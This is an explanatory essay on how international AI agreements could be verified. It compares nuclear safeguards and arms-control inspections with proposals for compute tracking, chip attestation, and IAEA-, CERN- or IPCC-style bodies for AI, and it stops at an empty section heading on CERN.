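# International Institutions and Agreement Verification in AI Governance Research: From an Abstract Question to Technical Mechanisms

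## What it takes to check an agreement on AI

International AI governance covers the ways states might jointly set rules for artificial intelligence. Since the 2010s, some researchers in the field have studied whether governments that distrust one another could agree to restrain the most powerful AI systems, and how each could check whether the others were complying. No treaty yet limits the computing power a state may use for an AI system, so these researchers draw their evidence mostly from older agreements, especially those on nuclear weapons.

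Verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement do what it requires, using evidence that does not rest on their word. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) add that verification should be very likely to detect cheating, and should detect it before the cheating state has gained a meaningful advantage.

### The rule, the institution and the check

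An agreement of this sort has three parts. The rule limits what the parties may do, for example by banning missiles of a certain range or AI systems built with more than a certain amount of computing power. The institution administers the rule, keeps the records and handles disputes. The means of checking are the inspectors, instruments and satellites that supply the evidence.

The nuclear case has a rule, an institution and a check. The rule is in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The institution is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, whose Statute charges it "to establish and administer safeguards". These safeguards are the check, a system of declarations, material accounting and inspections for nuclear material.

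An agreement's rule, the means of checking compliance and the institution that administers it can also exist separately, as the history in Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, shows. A 2002 US-Russian treaty limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 strategic warheads but had no explicit provisions for verification. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force, yet its worldwide network of monitoring stations is largely running. So a proposal to copy the IAEA for AI, like several made in 2023, settles who would administer an agreement, but the rule and the means of checking it still have to be designed.

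Two other institutions often come up as models, and neither exists to inspect anyone. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, runs large accelerators that its member states jointly fund. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses published research on climate change for governments.

### Why rivals turn down restraint that would benefit both

Suppose two rival states are both arming, and both would be better off if neither did. A mutual limit would save them money without changing the military balance between them. But if neither can see what the other builds, a state that keeps to the limit risks falling behind a rival that doesn't. Each then has a reason to keep arming, even if it would have honoured the deal.

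Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this familiar account is incomplete. A state can usually prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect, so the account also needs to explain why a state would refuse inspections.

Their answer comes from a bargaining model with two states, here the prover, which must show that it is not arming, and the verifier, which checks. In each period the prover can pay a cost *k* to try to arm in secret, and the attempt succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the verifier detects it with probability τ. Success becomes public at once, so a cheating prover loses the rewards of the deal with probability λ + τ(1 − λ). To put illustrative numbers on that: with λ at 0.1, raising τ from 0.2 to 0.9 raises the chance of losing the rewards from 28% to 91% per period. When the prover stays closed to inspectors, a deal can hold if

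δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ(*W* − *V*) − *k*

Here *S* is the value that the deal creates for the two sides together, *W* is what the prover could expect from a conflict once newly armed, *V* is what it gets if the deal collapses, and δ discounts the future. The left side is what the prover could lose by cheating, and the right side is what it could expect to gain. Better monitoring raises only the left side. Coe and Vaynman show that if access had no other effect, some level of monitoring would make a deal possible however great the temptation to cheat.

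But access can also endanger the prover. Inspectors who confirm that a base holds no forbidden missiles also learn its layout, and perhaps how to attack it. The verifier may then prefer using that knowledge to keeping the deal. The prover therefore faces a transparency-security trade-off. It must give enough access for the verifier to detect cheating without revealing secrets worth exploiting. If the verifier needs more access than the prover can safely give, the two cannot agree.

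Iraq is their starkest case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors, mainly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that had concealed the programmes. That office also protected Saddam's life, at a time when the United States was trying to have him overthrown and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The US government took the obstruction as proof that Iraq was hiding weapons.

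Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships, which took years to build, mostly in the open, so spies and newspapers were enough to check compliance. They failed to limit aircraft and armies. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and finding out which it was making would have required inspectors. Britain refused to allow them because it feared they would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

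By Coe and Vaynman's count, the arms races they study make up almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. That figure measures the size of the cases, not how much of the arming the trade-off caused. Their argument about the cause rests on their reading of officials' motives. In a later book, Vaynman instead stresses the uncertainty that follows a change of leadership or social unrest as an opening for arms control. A workable method of checking may be necessary for many agreements but not enough to bring one about.

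The severity of the trade-off depends on what is being limited. Small objects that a state can build quickly at many sites require more intrusive inspection than battleships do. So do technologies that also have civilian uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) treats this as a separate dilemma, because states want to curb the military use of a technology without giving up valuable civilian ones. The trade-off also depends on what other secrets are kept in the same building. A neutral body could in principle ease the problem by reporting only whether a state complies, but both sides would have to believe that it is impartial and that no spies have infiltrated it, which is harder to believe after the inspections in Iraq.

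### How nuclear verification works

Under safeguards, a state declares to the IAEA what nuclear material it holds and where, and inspectors check the declaration by measuring the material and taking samples. In material accounting, the stock at the start of a period, plus what came in, minus what went out, should match the stock at the end. Container seals and plant cameras show whether anyone has moved material between visits. In a report on Iran, the IAEA (2025) gives one month as its goal for detecting the diversion of a "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium, roughly the amount from which a bomb might be made.

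All this takes a good deal of labour. IAEA inspectors spent more than 14,000 days at nuclear sites in 2023, according to the trade journal NEI Magazine. In 2025 they carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications at over 1,400 facilities and other locations, according to the news site El Balad, which cites the agency's annual statement. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states that year and reached a conclusion for 179 of them.

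Those conclusions vary in strength. The agency found that all nuclear material in 75 states had remained in peaceful use. For another 63, it could say this only of declared material, because it was still assessing whether they had any undeclared material. The distinction goes back to 1991, when the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme showed that checking declared sites could reveal little about the rest of a country. Mayhew and colleagues describe the remedy, the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, under which states report more of their nuclear activity and inspectors may visit more places. Inspectors under any AI agreement would also have to confirm what a state has declared and look for what it has left out.

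IAEA safeguards stop working when inspectors lose access. In June 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities in Iran* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the IAEA could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was. Before the attacks of June 2025, the agency had estimated that the most sensitive part of the stock was 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. Since February 2026, inspectors had visited only one site, a power plant. Later in June, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said that an interim US-Iranian accord required inspections, days after an Iranian deputy minister had denied any plan to admit inspectors. *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026) reported that inspectors would first check whether the seals were intact and whether any material was missing.

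The United States and the Soviet Union first checked on each other through national technical means, which are a state's own ways of watching others without their help, such as satellites and intelligence. The first American reconnaissance satellites, the Corona series, returned more than 800,000 photographs between 1959 and 1972 (Glaser, 2024, *Nuclear Arms Control & Verification*). The SALT I agreement of 1972 barred new launch sites for land-based intercontinental missiles. Each side could check this by national technical means alone because missile silos are large and do not move.

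Missiles on trucks are harder to verify. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in force from 1988 to 2019, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, many of them mobile. To verify the ban, both sides accepted on-site inspections, in which foreign inspectors visit under agreed rules of access. Glaser counts 846 American and 1,846 Soviet missiles eliminated, and about 850 inspections. American negotiators had first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, but dropped the idea when their own government realized it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its factories on those terms.

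The compromise shows how an instrument can reduce the trade-off. At the Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk, American monitors watched the exits around the clock and used an industrial X-ray machine to confirm that only a permitted type of missile was leaving. Coe and Vaynman point out that the sensor could identify a banned missile without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones. Both governments knew that some violations might go undetected and judged the remaining risk tolerable.

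START I, which limited long-range nuclear forces from 1994 to 2009, went further, with twelve types of inspection and more than 1,100 visits. It also required each party, on request, to open the roofs of its missile garages and display the mobile launchers so that the other side's satellites could photograph them. Its successor, New START, cut the types of inspection to two, largely to save money. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026 without a replacement.

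None of these arrangements offered certainty. Negotiators aim for an acceptable chance of catching a significant violation, and what counts as significant depends on the agreed limit. Mayhew and colleagues observe that hiding a tenth of an arsenal matters far less when each side has 4,000 warheads than when each has 100, and that after full disarmament even one or two warheads could be decisive.

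### Chips, data centres and the size of a training run

An AI model consists largely of weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Developers set them in a training run, a long computation in which software feeds the model data and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its output. Inference is running a trained model, for instance to answer a question. Both training and inference use AI chips, specialized processors that perform enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. A data centre is a building that houses these chips, often thousands of them, with the power supply, cooling and cabling they need.

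Compute is the computing power used to build or run AI systems. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a number. A compute threshold is an amount above which a rule applies. Take a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the figure that Wasil and colleagues give for the most powerful systems of 2024. Suppose that each chip can perform 10^15 FLOP a second and achieves 40% of that in practice, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Then:

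- one chip delivers 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second, or about 3.5 × 10^19 a day;
- 10^26 FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days;
- a developer who wants to finish in 100 days needs about 29,000 chips.

A developer with 2,900 chips would need 1,000 days, nearly three years. Faster chips or better utilization would reduce these figures proportionally. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling (a rough assumption), the 100-day run needs more than 40 megawatts of continuous power.

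That scale is why a training run looks inspectable. Buying tens of thousands of costly chips can leave records, and running them together in one place gives off heat and loads the power grid. A large data centre is therefore hard to hide, as an interwar battleship was. Wasil and colleagues suggest using satellite and infrared images, electricity data and customs records to find an undeclared one. They also list ways to hide it: building it underground, releasing the heat into a large body of water, or placing it inside a power plant. Splitting the work among smaller sites would also make it harder to spot. Since 2024, researchers have disputed how well a count of FLOP still tracks what a model can do.

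Finding the building that houses the chips is easier than finding out what they are computing. The same chips can train a forbidden model or serve a permitted one to customers, and a photograph of the roof can't show which. Letting inspectors examine the computation itself could expose the model's weights, the training code or a customer's data. Even a visit inside may reveal little about what the chips did last month. Wasil and colleagues think inspectors would probably need chips that log their own activity to detect an unauthorized training run.

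## 2014 to 2022: the question before there were mechanisms

The first researchers to write about international control of AI asked whether states could cooperate at all, and said little about chips or inspections. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that machines far more capable than people might escape human control, and that rival projects racing to build them would skimp on safety. He favoured collaboration, including between countries, because it would reduce the pressure to hurry and make it easier to share the benefits. He did not work out how one party to an agreement would confirm that another was complying.

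Four years later, *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) turned such concerns into a long list of research questions. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, led a centre on AI governance at Bostrom's institute. He guessed that states would be more likely to cooperate on advanced AI if they had a strong common interest, trusted each other and agreed on what compliance meant. He thought it would also help if compliance were "easily, publicly, and rapidly verifiable" and if cheating brought little gain to the cheater and did little damage to its partners.

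AI looked worse than other fields on four of these six conditions, including verification. It had two advantages. The parties might come to see a race as a threat to everyone's survival, and China and the West were then on fairly good terms compared with the rivals in past arms races.

Dafoe also sketched four kinds of international body, in order of increasing power:

- a safety agency that sets standards, so that everyone knows what counts as compliance;
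- a body like the IAEA or the World Trade Organization (WTO), which also checks compliance, rules on violations and authorizes other states to impose sanctions;
- a body strong enough to enforce the rules itself;
- a body that controls the dangerous technology and has a monopoly on it.

He thought the first was almost certainly feasible. For the others, he asked whether great powers would "give up sufficient power to a global inspection agency or governing body". He didn't say what the inspectors would inspect. Dafoe hoped that "creative technical possibilities" would make compliance easier to verify, but he named none. He described work on ideal institutions as the least developed part of both his agenda and the field.

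### One organization or many

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Olivia Erdélyi and Judy Goldsmith proposed a single international AI organization that would draw on experts from several disciplines, develop a common framework for regulation and inform national policies. Their concerns ranged from self-driving cars and personalized political advertising to autonomous weapons, so they had in mind a general regulator rather than an inspectorate for one treaty. In the same year, Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI. The G7 countries turned it down in 2019, and the negotiations moved to the OECD.

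In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) used the history of trade, environmental and other agreements to examine whether one central body was a good idea. They treated centralization as a matter of degree. Trade is highly centralized under the WTO, while hundreds of separate and sometimes overlapping agreements cover the environment.

Their case for centralization begins with political power. The WTO is powerful enough that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Scattered bodies can also work against each other. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. A later amendment resolved this conflict with climate policy. A single organization also costs less to take part in, which matters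 most to poorer states and to civil society groups that cannot send people to every meeting.

On the other hand, large institutions take a long time to build. Nineteen countries took eight months to agree on a 26% tariff cut in 1947, while the 125 parties to the negotiations that began in 1986 took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. AI could change a good deal in that time. A central body may also adapt poorly once it exists. It gives lobbyists a single target, although powerful actors can also dominate a scattered system by sending people to every forum.

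International agreements also involve a choice between many members and strict rules. The negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement included few legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. AI presents the same difficulty, since the states that lead in AI may be the least willing to accept regulation.

Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body could help, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than having none. They recommended watching whether the existing patchwork organized itself. That seems a reasonable position for 2020, but the debate was about who would administer the rules and did not address how anyone would check compliance. The paper mentions large-scale computing resources as something a central body might govern, but leaves the specifics to others. The agency proposals of 2023 reopened the institutional question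 with particular models in mind.

### Arms control for military AI

States already had a forum for military AI in the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Since 2014, they had used it to discuss autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. In *How Viable Is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), Matthijs Maas, who also co-wrote the centralization paper, asked what experience with nuclear weapons could teach people who wanted to limit military AI.

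Maas drew three lessons. Norms can slow the spread of a weapon once states have built them into institutions. Organized communities of experts can initiate arms control. The third, less encouraging lesson is that complex military systems will sometimes fail in ways nobody foresees, so Maas thought a promise to keep humans in "meaningful" control gave too little assurance.

Accidents can also destroy an agreement. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, recall that Germany and Britain both began the Second World War trying to spare each other's cities. In August 1940 German bombers hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, Hitler launched the Blitz, and the restraint ended.

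They also ask why states give up some weapons and keep others. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical weapons, yet most governments have renounced only chemical weapons, because nuclear weapons are much more useful to the states that have them. Arms control succeeds most often when the weapon isn't especially valuable. If that pattern holds for AI, the systems that most need limits would be the hardest to limit.

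Lamberth and Scharre list intrusive inspections, rules about externally visible features, and restrictions on computing hardware as ways to check compliance. Rules about visible features suit some weapons quite well. An observer can estimate a drone's size or payload, but it is much harder to see whether its software lets it pick its own targets, and a software update could change that after the inspectors have left.

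### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, the United States was the only country with the bomb, and it offered to put the most dangerous nuclear activities under international control. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the episode in *International Control of Powerful Technology* as a rare case in which great powers seriously discussed how to avoid an arms race in a new technology.

The offer began as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, which consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer drafted for the State Department. They assumed that inspections alone would not be enough, so under their plan states would hand over every activity with a military application to a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority. The Authority would own the uranium mines and refineries, have reactors of its own, and spread its plants across countries so that no state would hold them all if the arrangement collapsed.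 States could still run power stations, using material that the Authority had "denatured" so that nobody could make a bomb from it.

The most detailed American scheme for nuclear control depended partly on that last step, a technical method that people at the time wrongly believed was possible.

Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that the scheme relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment. Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented his version on 14 June 1946 in a speech offering a choice "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). His plan instead threatened violators with swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, removed the Security Council veto in atomic matters, and returned mining and refining to private industry.

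A survey of Soviet resources would come first. The United States would hand over its own bombs and plants only in later stages, so it could have learned a good deal about its rival and then pulled out early, having given up little. Moscow faced a severe form of the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, because the survey might have shown the United States, then the only nuclear power, what to attack.

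Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counterproposal that reversed the order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. The United States could not accept this because it was the only country with bombs to destroy.

In December 1946, ten members of the Commission voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which the others understood as a veto. Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks failed for several reasons, each sufficient on its own. The American and Soviet governments had conflicting interests around the world and had distrusted each other increasingly since early 1945. By mid-1946, American officials had given up any hope they had of an agreement and were negotiating for propaganda. The Soviet side also wanted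 propaganda, along with information about the American programme. Both countries kept developing weapons during the talks, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

This makes it hard to say how much difference better verification would have made. A method that revealed less might have removed one Soviet objection, but it would have done nothing about the other disputes.

Zaidi and Dafoe draw nine lessons, several of them about how policy gets made. Governments may adopt proposals that would normally look naive if a technology is frightening enough and ordinary politics seems to have failed, as many people felt after the Second World War. But that support can be shallow and partly cynical. Officials who care mainly about national power may have to back a plan before it can become policy. Scientists can shape proposals, as Oppenheimer's group did, though opponents will call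 them politically naive. Secrecy, short-term goals and poor information are also obstacles. A failed attempt at cooperation can leave a country worse off than before.

The paper draws only cautious lessons for AI, because it studies a single case and historians have written less about the Soviet side. It also lists differences between the two cases, and most of the technological ones make AI the harder problem. Governments controlled early nuclear technology, while private companies lead in AI and already sell it across the economy. Nuclear tests are easier to detect from abroad than AI development. A state that is sure it can retaliate gains little from more warheads, but there is no known level at which more capable AI would stop being useful. Atomic bombs had also destroyed two cities before the talks began, while governments may have to act on AI without such a demonstration.

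### From institutions to checkable claims

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) started from a more modest problem. More than 80 organizations had published principles for developing AI responsibly, but outsiders had no good way to tell whether they followed them. The report was published that April, after a workshop the year before. Its 59 listed authors, including Dafoe and Paul Scharre, came from universities, think tanks and companies such as OpenAI and Google.

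Its central idea is the verifiable claim, a statement that could turn out to be false and for which someone can produce evidence. For example, an outsider could check the claim "We tested this system for the following faults before release," but "We take safety seriously" is too vague to qualify. The paper examines which tools would let developers prove such claims to users, regulators and each other, and makes ten recommendations in three groups.

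The institutional group covers third-party audits, exercises in which a team attacks a system to find its flaws, payments for reporting faults, and the sharing of information about accidents. In a third-party audit, an independent examiner gets privileged access to material that the company cannot publish, such as trade secrets or personal data, and tells the public whether the company's claims are accurate without revealing that material. The auditor needs enough information and a strong reason to be honest. Audits also need funding, and in 2020 there were no established techniques for auditing AI.

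The audit trail is one of the software mechanisms, alongside methods for interpreting models and protecting private data. It is a log of the steps in building and running a system, much like an aircraft's flight recorder. Developers could already record changes to their code, training runs and model outputs, but they lacked a standard for which records to keep, like the one in the nuclear power industry. A log is useful only if its owner can't secretly edit it, so the authors list protection against tampering as one of the design considerations.

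The hardware proposals went furthest towards what a treaty might need. A secure enclave is an isolated part of a computer in which a program can run protected from everything else on the machine, even if an intruder controls the rest. It can be combined with remote attestation, which works roughly as follows:

1. The hardware holds a secret key that its user cannot extract.
2. It measures some property of the system, for example which version of a program is running.
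3. It signs the measurement with the key.
4. A distant party checks the signature and so learns that the measurement is authentic.

The distant party learns one fact about the computation without entering the building or reading the data. This could in principle ease the conflict between proving compliance and keeping secrets. But in 2020, enclaves existed on general-purpose processors rather than on the specialized chips that large AI models need, and researchers had already broken the security of some of them. In one test on an ordinary processor, training a small model inside an enclave also took longer (12.9 minutes per pass through the data instead of 12.3) and produced a less accurate model (90.8% instead of 92.4%).

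A second hardware proposal was that developers precisely measure how much computing power a project uses. An auditor who finds that a company owns far more computing power than it reports using can ask what the rest was used for. This resembles the IAEA's material accounting, with computation in place of uranium. The report says computation is harder to account for, partly because chips can work with numbers of different precision. An operation on an 8-bit number needs different hardware from one on a 64-bit number, so a simple count of operations combines ones that aren't comparable.

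Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that narrow claims are easier to verify than broad ones, but that broad claims, such as whether a system is safe, matter more to the public. They also noted that making a claim checkable does not oblige anyone to check it, and that people who discover a false claim may lack the power to act on it.

### Did the field begin in April 2020?

*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a 2026 article by the verification hardware company Amodo, says the field "kicked off a month before the release of GPT-3" in 2020. The article doesn't name the paper it credits, but the date and the list of institutions fit the report by Brundage and colleagues. Amodo has a commercial interest in presenting verification as an established field.

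The claim has some merit, because the report brought computer security, hardware and policy specialists together to work on how to prove statements about AI development, and it described tools that later designs used. Some of the people involved also continued this work. Miles Brundage, the report's first author, is also an author of Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), *Verification for International AI Governance*, which deals directly with agreements between states.

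None of the ten recommendations in 2020 is about treaties. Arms control appears in an appendix, where the authors called hardware "uniquely governable, at least in principle". A chip can perform only a known number of operations a second, and its makers need physical materials that others can count and track, whereas code, data and finished models can be copied for almost nothing. The authors described these thoughts as exploratory and said it was unclear what hardware-based verification of an AI treaty would look like. Their only example was a bottleneck in manufacturing autonomous weapons.

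Dafoe had already put the question of how states could check on each other on his agenda in 2018, and secure enclaves and remote attestation also existed before the 2020 report. The report linked these technologies to the question, with much of the discussion in a few paragraphs at the back. The first full inspection scheme for large training runs did not appear until 2023, so 2020 is a fair starting date for the toolbox but too early for treaty verification.

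## 2023: proposals for an IAEA, a CERN and an IPCC for AI

In the spring of 2023, leading AI developers began asking for an international agency to supervise them. On 22 May, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, three of its leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published a proposal. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) said that AI might exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years, and that the world would then probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

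Their agency would have authority over any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether systems met safety standards and restrict how developers released them. Before the agency was created, companies could adopt some of its requirements voluntarily, and individual countries could then impose them. Projects below the threshold would not need licences or audits. The three wrote little about how inspectors would get the information they needed, only that tracking compute and energy use "could go a long way".

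In the same post, OpenAI argued against trying to stop superintelligence, because that would take something like "a global surveillance regime" and might still fail. It did not explain why the agency it proposed could work with less surveillance. To hold every large project to a limit, that agency would also have to find undeclared ones.

On 12 June, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told a press briefing in New York that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, though only member states could create one (reported in Lederer 2023, *UN chief terrified of AI becoming a ‘monster’ of hate and lies*; transcript in United Nations 2023, *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*). He liked the IAEA because it was "a very solid, knowledge-based institution" with some regulatory functions, and he did not mention its inspectors. In July he told the Security Council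 that he welcomed calls for a new UN body modelled on the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) or the IPCC, according to IISD, a think tank on sustainable development. These three bodies do very different work, so his support for an agency did not yet amount to support for inspections.

Many of the ideas proposed in 2023 were older. In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos (2023) reviewed 49 proposals for new AI bodies, including a 2013 proposal for a treaty under which states would regulate or suspend research that an expert panel found worrying. They sorted the proposals into seven models, based on whether the body would build scientific consensus, build political consensus, coordinate regulation, enforce limits, respond to emergencies, run joint research or distribute the benefits.

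The audience for this research changed in 2023. In May, the White House and the US Senate held meetings on AI, and prominent scientists warned publicly of a risk of extinction. In June, Britain announced a global summit. Some of the companies that an agency would regulate also helped to design it, since staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft co-wrote that summer's main papers. One critic, Howard, objected that central control over the most advanced systems would mainly benefit already powerful laboratories and anyone willing to steal their models.

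### Eight functions and four organizations

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Ho, Barnhart and colleagues including Allan Dafoe and Miles Brundage, is the most systematic of these papers. It drew on work discussed at a seminar in September 2022, before the rush of proposals. The paper first identifies the jobs that might need doing internationally, then considers which organizations could do them.

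They found eight functions. Four concern the technology itself: supporting AI safety research, building agreement about opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day), and giving more people access to it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping states apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips, data and models.

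They then grouped the functions into four possible organizations, each with existing or proposed precedents.

| Proposed body | What it would do | Precedents |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Assess opportunities and risks and advise governments | IPCC |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help states apply them, perhaps monitor compliance | ICAO, the IAEA, the Financial Action Task Force |
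| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or buy advanced AI and widen access to it | The vaccine alliance Gavi, the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank, the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946 |
| AI Safety Project | Give safety researchers computing power and access to leading models | CERN, the fusion project ITER |

Of the institutions Ho and colleagues proposed, only the Governance Organization might verify anything, and its methods could be more or less intrusive. In the mildest form, states would report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, goes further and examines whether each country has adopted the right rules. The most intrusive form would be finding and inspecting large data centres. Ho and colleagues expected agreement to become harder with each step. They thought adequate monitoring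 across major geopolitical divides would be "highly difficult", although the great powers might share an interest in safety.

The Governance Organization would face other problems. International standards take a long time to write, and models at the frontier one year were outdated and widely available the next. It would also have to decide which systems to leave alone when billions of people already used AI. States might refuse to join, or fear that others would cheat after joining.

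One answer to the last problem was for the Frontier AI Collaborative to give its technology only to states that accepted the rules. Stafford and Trager, whose argument Maas and Villalobos summarize, thought such a bargain could work when one state was far ahead. The others would give up a race they were going to lose in exchange for access to the technology, and the leader would keep its lead. Such a bargain offers little to two rivals who both think they can win.

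Ho and colleagues acknowledged that access to advanced AI through the Collaborative might not be enough to help poorer countries much, because they often lack the infrastructure, training and local businesses to use it. They also acknowledged that the most useful systems could be the most dangerous to spread. For example, a model good enough to find and repair weaknesses in a power grid's software could help someone attack the grid, and members might copy the model.

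### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) developed a version of the middle degree of intrusion. The proposed International AI Organization would certify whole jurisdictions and leave each country's regulator to deal with its companies. It would check that the regulator's rules and practice met a minimum standard. It could also monitor companies directly for governments that lacked the staff and asked for help.

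A jurisdiction that failed certification would lose trade. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could refuse to sell those jurisdictions specialized chips. Ho and colleagues cite a precedent in aviation, where states close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions without ICAO certification. Trager and colleagues add that certification could itself require a state to write these bans into its law. A state that stopped enforcing the bans would then lose its own certificate, which would discourage states from leaving the costly work of punishing violators to others, as they are normally tempted to do. States would have to coordinate to avoid enforcement.

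The design eases the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe, since foreign officials would not normally enter a company's laboratories. But it relies on trusting the national regulator. A government that wanted its companies to win a race could keep excellent rules on paper but tell its inspectors not to look too closely, and an outside body examining the regulator might not notice. The design is therefore better suited to countries worried about careless companies than to countries worried about each other.

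The proposal also leaves out military AI, which Trager and colleagues define as AI built under direct state authority for sensitive purposes. They proposed starting with civilian AI because private companies led the field, arms control would take longer, and a civilian regime could serve as a testing ground. But a state could take a project out of the regime by placing it under its defence ministry.

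Trade bans might conflict with WTO rules, which is presumably why an appendix covers trade law. The bans would also put less pressure on a country with a large home market and its own chip supply.

### The IAEA: what plays the part of uranium?

Nuclear safeguards work because a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Both are difficult to make, and inspectors can weigh them, so an agency that tracks them knows a good deal about who could build a bomb.

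In most of the 2023 proposals, compute had this role. OpenAI wanted compute to be tracked, and Trager and colleagues suggested exploring a registry of AI chip owners, with a unique identifier for each chip. The campaign group PauseAI wanted every training run above a certain size to require an agency's approval.

AI chips resemble uranium in that a few countries dominate the supply. But unlike a large undeclared stock of highly enriched uranium, a hall full of AI chips is an ordinary business asset and not suspicious in itself. Training also doesn't use up the chips, so a forbidden run leaves no gap in the inventory. The finished model is a file that can be stolen, and running it takes far less computing power than training it did, so even a perfect count of the world's large data centres might miss the thief.

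Ho and colleagues cite research suggesting that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a level of performance that cost $100 million to reach in 2023 would cost $10 million in 2025 and $1 million in 2027. An agency that monitored only training runs above a fixed size would gradually miss more of the models with the capabilities it was set up to control.

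According to Maas and Villalobos, Stewart thought that nobody could safeguard AI systems as the IAEA safeguards nuclear material. He thought a better model was the agency's advisory missions, in which outside experts assess whether a country planning a nuclear programme has adequate regulation. Trager and colleagues proposed something similar. Drexel and Depp thought that even if inspections worked technically, states would find such close oversight prohibitively hard to negotiate.

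Enforcement is a separate weakness. The IAEA refers violations to the UN Security Council, which may not act. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, members without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them, whereas an AI agreement would have to bind the states that already lead in AI. The Council's five permanent members account for 29 of the 36 entries in a count of significant machine-learning systems from 2022 that Trager and colleagues reproduce, and each could veto any response to a finding against it.

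Another problem with the IAEA model is how slowly the agency developed. The IAEA was founded in 1957 and adopted its first safeguards document in 1961. It took a leading role against the spread of nuclear weapons after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and gained stronger inspection powers only in 1997. At the same pace, an AI agency would take 40 years to gain comparable powers.

These objections concern the IAEA as an institution. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) set aside the question of an "IAEA for AI" and examined 24 of the agency's verification tools. For each, Krawec looked for an AI equivalent and assessed how complex it would be, whether one party could build it alone, who would want it and how soon it could be ready. The paper discusses three in detail.

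- **A database of public information** rates as highly feasible. The IAEA's system collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, tags them by country and facility, and ranks their relevance. Analysts then confirm or discard each item. Independent researchers could build one for AI without anyone's permission.
- **Voluntary reporting** rates as medium. States can tell the IAEA more than they must, for example about trade in uranium ore concentrate, and can report monthly instead of yearly. AI developers already publish documents describing their models' abilities and risks, and could add incident reports or the results of tests in which people try to make a model misbehave.
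- **A physical inventory** rates as low. Nuclear sites list all their material by type, quantity, form and location. Data centres could list their chips, memory, networking and cooling equipment, but only a central body with legal powers could compel them to do so.

Krawec rates tools by how easily someone could set them up, not by how much they would reveal to a suspicious rival. A public database depends on what becomes public, and a developer hiding a training run has no reason to disclose it. Krawec gives the lowest rating to a hardware list checked by inspectors, which would at least establish how many chips a site held. Perhaps the most transferable part of the IAEA's practice is cross-checking. Its analysts compare what a state declares with what inspectors find and what other sources suggest, so a state that lies has to keep its story consistent across all three.

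### CERN: a restraint on rivals, or one more of them?

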